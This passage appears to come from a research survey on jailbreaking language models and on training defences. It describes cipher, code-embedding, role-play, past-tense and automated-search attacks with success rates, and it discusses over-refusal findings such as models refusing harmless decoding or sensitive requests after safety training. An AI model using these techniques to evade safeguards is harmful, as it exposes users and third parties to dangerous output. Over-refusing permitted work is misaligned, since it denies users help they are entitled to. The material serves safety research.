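The averages rise as the stored request looks less like ordinary English. Ren and colleagues conclude that refusals generalise less well the further a prompt is from the safety data, but they ranked the three formats by intuition and did not measure that distance.

Reordering the words raised the success rate sharply on Claude 2 and both versions of GPT-4 but lowered it on the other five models. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models had trouble reassembling the request and often mistook its first word for the whole task. Greater distance therefore helped the attack only when the model could still follow the program.

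In smaller tests with 50 requests, the researchers changed other parts of the program. Claude 2 gave harmful answers 24% of the time when the program was in Python and 74% when it was in Go. They attribute the difference to Go's smaller share of training data. But the rate was 72% in C++, which they count among the popular languages, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

They also wrote some of the instructions as comments, which are ordinary-language notes inside a program. When the request was stored as a whole sentence, the comments cut the attack's success rate from 24% to 2% on Claude 2 and from 92% to 60% on Claude Instant 1. Claude 2 and GPT-4 tended to replace the harmful task with a harmless one. The comments' ordinary wording may have brought the prompt closer to what safety training covers.

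Another test supports a second explanation, that training on code gives models a strong tendency to finish programs. Adding a harmless sorting program to the prompt raised the success rate from 36% to 54% on Claude 2 and from 32% to 42% on the later GPT-4. Adding it to a plain request had no effect. The increases represent nine and five more successful requests, so the one on GPT-4 could be due to chance. If the explanation is right, CodeAttack combines mismatched generalization with competing objectives, as the Base64 attacks seem to do.

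### Harmful text as material for a task

Refusals can also depend on the task when everything is in plain English. Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, collected 6,985 harmful documents by attacking two language models. They then asked Llama 2 models to do routine work on the documents, such as summarising them. These are the shares of documents that the seven-billion-parameter model processed without refusing:

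| Task | 1,000 most harmful documents | 1,000 least harmful documents |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Judge the sentiment | 10.5% | 31.4% |
| Answer a question about the document | 9.4% | 23.6% |
| Translate into Chinese | 2.3% | 19.0% |

The model refused translation requests most often, questions less often and summarisation requests least often. Google's Gemini Pro showed a similar gap between summarisation and translation, summarising 28 of 100 documents and translating four.

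Fu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches models to be useful at many language tasks, while safety training concentrates on open questions. This could explain the result for summaries but not the one for translation, which is also a standard task in instruction tuning. Length may also matter, since the model processed long harmful documents more readily than short ones in most tasks, and safety data usually contains short texts.

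The model was more likely to comply with a task if it had already complied with another. After it had summarised a document, the share of the most harmful documents that it would translate rose from 2.3% to 21.0%. This resembles the many-shot attacks.

A summary or translation of a document the user already has may give them little new help, and moderators and researchers need such summaries and translations. The figures also count any response other than a refusal as processing. They are good evidence that refusal rates differ between tasks, but a higher figure isn't always a worse result.

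### Decoding a request and recognising its purpose

Cipher attacks often fail on weak models because the models can't decode the text, as was the case for GPT-3.5 Turbo with Base64. A stronger model can decode more, but it may also be better at recognizing a harmful request once it has decoded it, so greater ability could make a model either more or less vulnerable.

In the CipherChat tests, newly invented letter ciphers did not work even with more than ten examples. A year later, in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught such ciphers to GPT and Claude models in the prompt. They could adjust each cipher's difficulty, and medium difficulty worked best on the two models where they tested this. When a cipher was too hard, models wrote nonsense.

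The attack succeeded on 86.3% of HarmBench requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eleven older encodings together succeeded on 20.9%, but the new attack had 20 attempts per request, and a single attempt succeeded less than half as often as all 20 combined. Huang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but their main results only partly support this. The attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o mini (64.1%) than on the larger GPT-4o (59.1%), and more often on Claude 3 Haiku than on the larger Claude 3 Opus.

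Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five models only to decode texts, not to act on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best decoder, but with the shifted alphabet it reproduced only 64% of harmful instructions exactly, compared with 99% of harmless texts. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, at 76% and 90%.

Claude's partial-match score fell as steeply as its exact-match score, which suggests that it refused whole texts instead of making small mistakes. With a reversed alphabet, its exact-match score also fell but its partial-match score stayed high, so its errors there were mostly small mistakes. Claude was the best decoder and also the most likely to refuse harmful content. Maskey and colleagues count this as over-refusal, because decoding a text is not the same as carrying out a request in it.

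#### Models from 2025 and 2026

The strongest models have largely lost the protection that came from being unable to decode ciphers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on science questions using 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its longest reasoning, lost 7.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku could not. Earlier work on the "jailbreak tax" had found much larger losses for some attacks. The new test measures a model's accuracy under a jailbreak, not whether it would refuse a harmful request.

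In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests written in newly invented letter ciphers, with reasoning turned off. The weaker models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, produced gibberish or vague fragments. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers in all five trials. GPT-5.5 could hold a conversation in the cipher but refused in four of five trials. It complied when Rivasseau added another known jailbreak.

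These results suggest that models are most vulnerable when they have only recently learned to decode a cipher, and become less vulnerable once they learn to recognize harmful requests written in it. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because there were only five trials per model and very few different requests. GPT-5.5 may also have had better safety training, regardless of its ability.

### Reasoning models

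Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. When Rivasseau left reasoning on, the models decoded the request into English, planned their reply in English and followed their safety training. In 2023, GPT-4 had similarly written out a Base64 request in plain English and then refused it. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, doesn't let users turn reasoning off, and Rivasseau expects it and later Claude models to resist this attack for the time being.

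Reasoning can make a model less safe. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, each with reasoning switched on and off and the weights unchanged. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% with 1.7 billion parameters and from 18.3% to 20.0% with 8 billion. The test covered harmful requests in general, not just coded ones, but it may help explain the difference from Rivasseau's result. Decoding a cipher into plain English protects a model only if the model reliably refuses plain requests, and these small models often failed to refuse them.

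*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reviews other conflicting findings. In one study, attacks succeeded on 34.94% of requests to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 39.14% of those to a version without reasoning. In another, large reasoning models were consistently safer with reasoning disabled. The review suggests that reasoning looks harmful mainly when the attack is designed to exploit it. One such attack, which manipulates the visible reasoning, cut refusals from 98% to below 2%.

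A safe final answer can also follow unsafe reasoning. In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025), reasoning models given encoded requests often decoded them, flagged them as potentially harmful, began to comply anyway and then corrected course. Companies can hide the reasoning of a hosted model, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. In the DeepSeek family, the model with 8 billion parameters resisted attacks better than those with 14 and 32 billion, so robustness did not rise steadily with size.

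### Filters that cannot read the code

A separate filter must also be able to decode a request to recognize it as harmful. Wei and colleagues predicted this in 2023 but did not test any filters. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) made such tests easier by including four of the CipherChat encodings in its standard set of harmful requests. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) compared four filters on that set, and only GPT-4 detected any of the encoded requests, and only in two of the four encodings.

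Filters that check answers for harm have a similar problem. OpenAI's moderation tool reduced CodeAttack's success rate by no more than eight percentage points on the five models tested.

Anthropic's newer classifiers did better in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, and most jailbreaks rarely got past them. Some complex ciphers got through for 52% to 92% of harmful biology prompts, but the models lost about a third of their accuracy when decoding them. This loss shrinks as models improve.

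There are far too many possible letter substitutions to train a filter on each one. Rivasseau proposes a classifier that looks for any attempt to communicate in code, harmful or not. A service could decline to continue such a conversation without banning the user, who may only be playing with a puzzle.

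## A survey that sorts attacks by the capability they use

Attacks that use translations, ciphers, harmful examples and prefills first appeared in separate studies, which often gave different names to much the same trick. Lin and colleagues set out to organize such attacks in a survey published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in February 2025. They argue that the seemingly unrelated strategies people have found by trial and error all stem from what language models can do and how developers train them.

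### Four families

Completion compliance attacks use a model's tendency, learned in pretraining, to continue a text. Lin and colleagues say these attacks therefore work even on models without instruction tuning, although such models refuse little in the first place.

Instruction indirection uses a model's ability to follow detailed instructions, which comes from instruction tuning. The attacker disguises the purpose of a request, or surrounds it with so many other demands that the model complies without detecting the harm.

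Generalization glide attacks use skills that models can apply beyond the data they learned them from, such as answering in Zulu with knowledge from English text. Lin and colleagues attribute these skills to the combination of pretraining and instruction tuning. Safety data covers these skills less well, as with mismatched generalization.

Model manipulation requires control over the model's settings, internal state or weights. It depends more on how a company releases a model than on any stage of training.

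Each family has three subtypes. The last column names in-context learning, autoregressive generation or domain transfer where a subtype mainly relies on it.

| Family | Subtype | What the attacker does | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion compliance | Affirmative suffixes | Ends the prompt with the start of a willing answer | Autoregressive generation |
| Completion compliance | Context switching | Uses separators or a change of subject to make earlier instructions lose their effect | Autoregressive generation |
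| Completion compliance | In-context learning | Shows examples of compliance | In-context learning |
| Instruction indirection | Input euphemisms | Rephrases the revealing words | – |
| Instruction indirection | Output constraints | Demands a certain style, format or task | – |
| Instruction indirection | Virtual simulation | Asks what happens in an imagined scene or program | Domain transfer, for programs |
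| Generalization glide | Languages | Translates the request | Domain transfer |
| Generalization glide | Ciphers | Encodes the request | Domain transfer |
| Generalization glide | Personification | Gives the model a character, or tries to persuade it | Doubtful |
| Model manipulation | Decoding manipulation | Changes how the program picks tokens | Autoregressive generation |
| Model manipulation | Activation manipulation | Alters the internal state as the model runs | – |
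| Model manipulation | Fine-tuning | Trains the model further | – |

Lin and colleagues consider generalization attacks particularly powerful and think completion attacks have become less effective as defences improved. This ranking is an informed impression, because they give no success rates for the comparison and the papers they reviewed used different models, requests and judges.

### Attacks found by automated search

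People can write attacks by hand or use a program to find them. Lin and colleagues describe such programs as searches with three parts.

The state space is the set of texts the program may try, like the positions in the maze. Some programs change the whole prompt. Others change only a suffix meant to work after many different requests.

The program uses the goal to check whether it has succeeded or is getting closer. A direct goal is an answer that a judge model rates as harmful. However, a search can exploit the judge's mistakes, and more accurate judges tend to be slower. A proxy goal is an easier target that often accompanies success, such as a high probability that the answer opens with agreement. Proxies speed up the search but can mislead it. For example, making a request more complicated helps much more against some models than others.

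The operation is how the program produces the next text. The program can have a language model rewrite the last attempt, combine parts of two earlier prompts, or use the target's gradients to choose which token to replace.

Automated searches often take their goal or starting point from prompts that people wrote by hand. People had noticed that a model seldom refuses once it has begun its reply agreeably, and several search programs now look for prompts that produce such an opening. Other programs start from a library of prompts that people have shared, alter them and add the successful versions to the library. Researchers can also find new strategies by reading the prompts a search produces. Lin and colleagues see manual and automated approaches as complementary, since people invent more varied attacks and programs cover the possibilities more systematically.

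Of the 20 search methods that Lin and colleagues list, 14 use proxy goals. Eight of these aim at instruction indirection, four at an agreeable opening, one at context switching and one at a reward function. None aims at a language, a cipher or a persona, so automated testing in these areas was limited. Lin and colleagues point out that researchers could substitute such goals, and Huang and colleagues partly filled the gap later in 2024 with adjustable ciphers.

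### Attacks that fit several families

Lin and colleagues put in-context learning in the completion family because it emerges during pretraining. This grouping makes sense if attacks are sorted by the stage of training that produces the capability they use. It is less helpful to a developer choosing a defence, since rejecting prefills does not stop attacks that use in-context examples.

Role play fits more than one of the survey's categories. Lin and colleagues put it under generalization, because models learn from pretraining text how different people speak and behave. They cite Shah and colleagues (2023), who raised the success rate on GPT-4 from less than 1% to over 40% by adapting requests to personas. But the survey puts fictional scenes under instruction indirection, and many role-play prompts contain both a character and a scene. Its main example of conflicting instructions is also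 a well-known persona prompt. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) instead groups impersonation and fictional scenarios as one of its seven families of attacks.

The personification subtype also includes persuasion, in which the attacker argues for an exception to a rule. A model must understand human argument to be persuaded, but nearly every prompt relies on some ability of this kind. This definition of "capability" is too broad to distinguish attacks that argue with a rule from attacks that bypass it.

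Some placements are doubtful. Lin and colleagues file SelfCipher under ciphers, although it encodes nothing. They also mention automatic prompt rewriting under activation manipulation, a category they define as requiring access to the weights. One method they cite there rewrites prompts, and they list it again among the search methods.

Combined attacks are hard to classify in any catalogue that puts each attack in one category. *SoK* classifies them by their dominant mechanism, but a multi-turn attack written by a language model fits equally well in its category for attacks written by another language model and its category for attacks that take several turns. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* has a separate category for mixed attacks and lists ten that use text alone, two of which combine all three weaknesses in the taxonomy.

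### Three classifications compared

The domain-based taxonomy starts from two failure modes described in 2023, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Researchers still use them to sort attacks, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

The taxonomy represents a model's pretraining data as one large region, where each answer has a helpfulness score and a harmfulness score, both from 0 to 1. Later training data covers a helpful area and a harmful area of this region. Objectives compete where the two areas overlap, and generalization is mismatched in the parts of the region that neither covers.

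The taxonomy's third weakness is a lack of robustness in parts of the harmful area where training examples are sparse. There, a small change to a request, such as a typo or an added string of tokens, can turn a refusal into an answer. This picture is conceptual, and nobody can yet determine where a given prompt lies in it.

The survey and the taxonomy place many of the same attacks differently:

| Attack | Lin and colleagues | Domain-based taxonomy |
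|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples in the prompt | Completion compliance | Competing objectives |
| Persona or persuasion | Generalization glide | Competing objectives |
| Answer begun by the attacker | Completion compliance | Mismatched generalization, output |
| Low-resource language or cipher | Generalization glide | Mismatched generalization, input |
| Changed sampling settings | Model manipulation | Mismatched generalization, output |
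| Searched-for suffix | Search, often for an agreeable opening | Lack of robustness |

They clearly agree only about languages and ciphers. The disagreements matter where they lead to different expectations.

The 2023 failure modes can be used to predict which changes to a prompt will make an attack fail. Wei and colleagues tested one such change by inverting the rules against refusing.

The survey's families imply when a weakness should appear during training. Completion attacks should work before instruction tuning, and instruction indirection should become effective only afterwards. Lin and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could do so on a model whose developer has released every training stage. They would first have to teach the base model to refuse, since otherwise the attacks would have no refusals to overcome.

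According to the domain-based taxonomy, a model will comply with some requests that closely resemble ones it refuses. The remedy for these failures would be more training examples of familiar kinds, whereas mismatched generalization requires new kinds of examples.

The survey's distinction between input and output also helps show where defences belong. A filter can check a translated request before the model reads it, but this doesn't stop attacks on the text of the answer. To stop those, the provider has to restrict who may write or alter that text, as Anthropic later did when it stopped accepting prefills for Claude.

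### Finding gaps in tests

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers for *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a catalogue that is most useful as a checklist. They sorted the attacks into 507 types and placed each type in a grid of four goals and six techniques. One well-known method of searching for suffixes appeared under 29 names.

The survey then places three major benchmarks on the grid. HarmBench tests only attempts to get past safety training, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test only instructions hidden in the outside data that AI agents read. Together the three cover at most 6 of the 24 combinations. These benchmarks and three others all omit attacks meant to make a service slow or expensive, although researchers have published such attacks.

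A place on the grid can be empty even when researchers have studied that kind of attack. According to Iyer and colleagues, both agent benchmarks test the theft of information through hidden instructions, but their own catalogue has no attack type in that place. This is probably because each type gets only one place, so an attack that hijacks a tool to steal data counts only as hijacking.

They also measured how consistently people and models classify attacks. Two people chose the same place on the grid for 86.1% of 115 attacks. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks, it agreed with the original goal for 94.5% of them but with the exact place on the grid for only 80.5%. An attacker's goal is evidently easier to judge than how the attack works, which Lin and colleagues try to classify with their families.

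*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* used a taxonomy of mechanisms to choose twelve attacks but left one out of the results because of a problem with the evaluator. On eight open-weight models and 264 requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The most successful attacks included role-play, templates and attacks that wrap the request in another structure.

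Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They may have been robust, misread the altered prompts, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Testing an example from each category also doesn't make the average representative of real attacks, because the average depends on which examples the testers choose.

The same checklist can guide training. A developer can train the model on examples from some families and hold out another for testing, to see whether the model has learned more than the particular attacks in its training data.

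### Do similar attacks work the same way inside a model?

How similar two prompts look doesn't reliably show whether they affect a model in the same way. Researchers can't settle that question with a catalogue based on prompts and training stages, so they have to examine the model's internals. Two studies from 2024 seem to give opposite answers.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* calculated a "jailbreak vector" for each type of attack, which is the average change in the model's internal state when the attack is added to a request. The researchers then subtracted one type's vector while the model answered prompts of other types, all of which had previously succeeded. They tested this on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The average success rate fell from 100% to below 14% for every vector and below 5% for most. Subtracting a random vector of the same size only reduced it to between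 57% and 71%. Vectors from attacks in one of the two failure modes described in 2023 also worked against attacks in the other, which suggests a shared mechanism.

A simpler explanation is that every successful attack moves the model from refusing to answering, so every vector probably contains that movement, and subtracting a vector may just make the model refuse more. In that case, the attacks would have the same result but might have different causes. The study also left out Base64 and a letter-shifting cipher, two of the clearest cases of domain transfer.

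*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open-weight models. The researchers trained probes on each model's internal state at the end of the prompt to predict whether an attack would succeed. On attack methods included in their training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% on three of the models. When the researchers left one attack out of the training data and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often no better than guessing. Only Mistral gave consistently better results.

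Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt. But some attacks succeeded far more often than others, so a probe could predict success on familiar attacks partly by detecting which attack was used. That would not help it with a new attack, even one that worked in the same way as a familiar one.

Both findings could be right if attacks start in different ways but all weaken the model's tendency to refuse. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that attack templates suppress a small set of attention heads, and that suppressing these heads is enough to make an attack succeed. Other heads still respond to harmful content. Its main experiments covered only strongly aligned models with seven or eight billion parameters.

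*HARC* found different signals when models read a persona prompt, a reworded request and a request in code. It also examined the first 32 tokens of the answers, where the signs of harm returned in all three cases. The persona and rewording attacks now looked much like ordinary harmful answers, but the code attack remained a separate group with weaker signals.

#### Role play taken apart

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on a single catalogued type, role play. The researchers paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and put both into four role-play prompts. Four open-weight models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without role play, and between 0% and 10.4% with it.

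To see what happened inside, they compared the average internal states for harmful and harmless requests. Let $r$ be the difference between the two averages without role play, and $\delta$ the difference with it. Their score is:

$$\rho=\frac{\delta\cdot r}{r\cdot r}$$

A score of 1 means that role play left the difference at full strength in its original direction. If the difference kept its direction but shrank to a tenth of its length, the score would be 0.1. When role play overcame a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. When the model still refused, the score where the answer begins was 0.26 to 0.30. The models apparently still represented the harm, but little of that signal reached the point where a refusal would start.

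Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each prompt into a character, a scene and closing instructions about the task and format. Adding the scene to the closing instructions raised the share of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points. Adding the closing instructions to the scene raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the character to both raised it by another 12.4 points.

On these figures, role play belongs at least as much with instruction indirection as with generalization. But the character could add less because the other two parts were already in place. The prompts also used professional settings such as military intelligence, and a famous fictional persona might have a larger effect.

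Different parts of a single prompt also worked through different parts of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the output of three attention heads in one layer with their output from a prompt without the scene cut harmful answers by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, the most effective replacement was of a different kind of component in an earlier layer, and it cut harmful answers by 33.3 points.

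Changing the internal state to counteract the scene also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. This supports the suspicion that such changes, including the subtraction of jailbreak vectors, work partly by making models refuse more in general.

#### Testing whole families

Deng and colleagues found continuation heads in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, which are evidence for the mechanism behind completion compliance. The researchers suggest that prefills and suffixes found by search also exploit the model's tendency to continue text, but they tested only one attack, which moves an instruction outside the user's turn. It is unknown whether attacks that put harmful examples in the prompt depend on the same heads.

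None of these studies sorted its attacks into the survey's four families. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* comes closest to testing the families, because it compared the vectors of many attack types. Most pairs were moderately similar, scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. In the two Vicuna models, persona prompts grouped with prompts that ask for a compliant opening, although the survey puts personas under generalization and compliant openings under completion. The grouping was less clear in the other two models, and it may partly reflect similar wording. If the families correspond to internal mechanisms, vectors should be more alike within a family than between families, which researchers could check on any open-weight model.

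## Training models to refuse disguised requests

Developers can often train a model to resist an attack they already know. Fine-tuning made many-shot prompts much less effective, training on responses with harmful openings taught models to switch to refusing, and translated safety data helped in some languages. But attackers can disguise requests in forms missing from the training data, so a lasting fix would have to work on those forms too.

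### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a very small change of form. They took 100 restricted requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as questions about the past. The questions were in plain English, with no role play, code or rules about the answer. Each request got 20 attempts, and the attack counted as successful if any of them drew a harmful answer. The researchers repeated the test with the future tense. These are the success rates on five of the models:

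| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama 3 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

The number of attempts explains only part of the increase, because a single past-tense attempt already succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The measured success rates differ by 18 to 42 percentage points between judges, so the exact values are uncertain.

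R2D2's developers trained it against strings of tokens found by automated search, but this did not protect it from requests rephrased in the past tense. Similarly, GPT-4o resisted this older attack better than the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo but was more vulnerable to the past tense. According to the Llama judge, strings that researchers had found by searching on another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o, while rephrasing in the past tense succeeded on 47% and 65%, respectively.

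Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons why the future tense worked less well than the past tense. Safety data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Treating them that way would be partly sensible, since many questions about past crimes deserve an answer, but the models erred by giving details that went beyond history. The attack worked best when general knowledge was enough for a harmful answer, and less well on subjects such as harassment, probably because the wording revealed the purpose.

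### Adding the missing examples

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. To limit over-refusal, they mixed in ordinary conversations, from roughly 900 in one training set to 19,000 in another, while keeping the number of refusal examples the same.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
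|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests that were not in its training data, so it had not just memorised 50 refusals. However, the training mixture that first stopped the attack also made the model refuse about a fifth of a set of harmless requests on sensitive topics. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve this trade-off. They did not report refusals of harmless questions about history, which this training seems most likely to affect.

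They also did not test the repaired model on other disguises, so the experiment shows only that a developer can close a known gap with a few hundred examples.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that refusals carry over between languages more easily than between tenses, because models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but have to distinguish past from present. They did not examine the models' internal representations to check this. The weak refusals in Zulu and Tajik also show that transfer between languages has limits.

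### Consistency training

Instead of collecting refusals for each new disguise, a developer can use the model's own response to the plain request. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, adapted this method from earlier work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's opinion. It has four steps:

1. Collect plain harmful requests and make disguised versions of each, for example by adding role play or surrounding the request with harmless ones.
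2. Let the model answer both versions.
3. Keep the pairs in which it refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one.
4. Fine-tune the model to respond to the disguised request with the refusal it gave to the plain one.

If $x$ is the plain request, $\tilde{x}$ the disguised one and $y$ the model's original response to $x$, the fourth step minimises:

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde{x},\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

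This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model generates the refusals, so nobody has to write them. If the developer changes the content rules, the model can generate new refusals that follow them.

Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal states instead of its words. This method penalises the squared difference between the model's states for the disguised request and the original model's states for the plain one. It compares only the final tokens that both prompts share, because training on every position made the model unstable.

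#### Results on Gemini

The training requests came from HarmBench and produced between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily each model refused. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, training on answers cut attack success on a test set called ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%. Reasoning was off in these tests. The table compares the two methods' averages over ClearHarm and a second set of attacks, and its last column covers 191 harmless requests that look harmful.

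| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching internal states | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Matching answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Matching answers gave much better protection but increased over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues call the drop in harmless requests answered substantial in one passage, but call the effect on following instructions small in another. The first description fits the table better. Part of the drop comes from their choice of final version, since some other settings gave less over-refusal but also less protection. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers would solve the problem, but they left these out to compare the methods alone.

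The over-refusal tests measure only whether the model answered, not how well. On a general knowledge test, models trained on refusals from an older model consistently scored lower than models trained on their own refusals, which supports generating fresh answers with the model being trained. But Gemini 2.5 Flash answered significantly more of one set of harmless requests when trained on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash than when trained on its own.

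These tests mixed disguises from the models' training data with new ones. The combined attack success rate of 5.7% is encouraging, but the rate for new disguises alone could be higher.

#### When the surrounding text matters

Consistency training relies on the model responding correctly to the plain request. If it doesn't, the training could make it consistently unsafe, so Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain version. Developers can't use this method to teach a model to refuse requests on a subject where it already answers direct ones.

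The method also assumes that the added text is irrelevant. That is reasonable for an invented role whose only purpose is to get an answer, but a model that learned to ignore too much context could treat a moderator's request to summarize a threatening message like a request to write one. Irpan and colleagues mention this risk in general terms and say that their tests were not exhaustive.

### Correcting the model's own attempts

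*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy training, in which the model trains on text it produces during training, instead of fixed refusals. Fixed refusals show the model what to write, but not how to correct the answers it tends to write under attack.

The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, sees the disguised request and writes an answer. The other, the teacher, never changes and sees only the plain request. It doesn't write anything, but calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The training signal for token $t$ is:

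$$\delta_t=\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid \tilde{x},\,y_{<t})-\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

If the student gives an agreeing first word a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.001, δ is log 600, or about 6.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the student gives a refusing word a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.9, δ is about −1.5, and training makes the word more likely. The average of δ over the student's answers measures the divergence between the two copies.

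The teacher can only correct outputs that it is unlikely to produce. If its refusals are shallow, it may assign the later tokens of a harmful answer almost the same probability as the student does, since both models are given the same harmful opening. Most of the training signal would then fall on the first few tokens. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a similar method but sometimes instruct the frozen teacher to refuse, which should make its corrections stronger.

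#### Results and effects on ability

Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models on 100 HarmBench requests. The disguises came from public collections made with PAIR, a program in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request. They tested the models on 100 other requests, disguised in the same way, and compared the new method with Irpan and colleagues' training on fixed answers. These are the attack success rates:

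| Model | Before training | Fixed answers | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% |

The two methods did about equally well here. To make the test harder, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded on an average of 97% of requests to the original models. Against models trained on fixed answers, they succeeded on about 12% of requests for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The two methods differed little on gpt-oss-20b.

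These figures come from the detailed results, where the average for fixed answers is 5%. The abstract implies 13%, and the introduction gives 87%, which appears to be the defence's success rate rather than the attacker's. The advantage of on-policy training under this attack is therefore probably real but much smaller than the introduction suggests.

The difference in ability was larger. Training gpt-oss-20b on fixed answers reduced its accuracy to single digits on science, mathematics and instruction-following tests, while the on-policy version kept much more of its ability. Fixed answers also made this model over-refuse significantly more.

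The training settings may explain part of this. Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for fixed answers, which makes each change to the weights larger. They also used one fixed answer per request, but three to eight student answers per request at each on-policy step. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method before choosing one. A comparison with similar tuning would show more clearly whether training a model on its own answers is what protects its abilities.

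#### Disguises of the same kind

The ordinary test used PAIR disguises, as the training did, so it shows that the models could refuse new requests in a familiar kind of disguise. The trained attacker offers some evidence about unfamiliar disguises, because it could look for wordings that the PAIR collections lacked. But it was a seven-billion-parameter model trained for a fixed number of rounds, and a stronger attacker with more time might do better.

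The tests also didn't cover low-resource languages, ciphers, prefilled answers or long series of examples. A model could learn to refuse harmful requests hidden in invented stories and still answer one written in Zulu, particularly if it recognises harm less reliably in that language. A test that holds out a whole family of disguises from training would also need harmless requests disguised in the same ways. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

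### Reasoning over written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of its rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. A model that learns only from examples has to infer the rules. OpenAI used this method for o1 and the other models in that series.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives this model requests together with the relevant safety rules and has it write out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that is also given the rules filters out poor examples. Next, OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that the model has to recall and apply the rules. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the rules, again using a reward model with access to them.

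Earlier methods also used written rules, but only to decide which answers to reward or imitate, so the model never learned the text of the rules. OpenAI argues that inferring rules from labelled examples needs more data and leaves the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests less clear.

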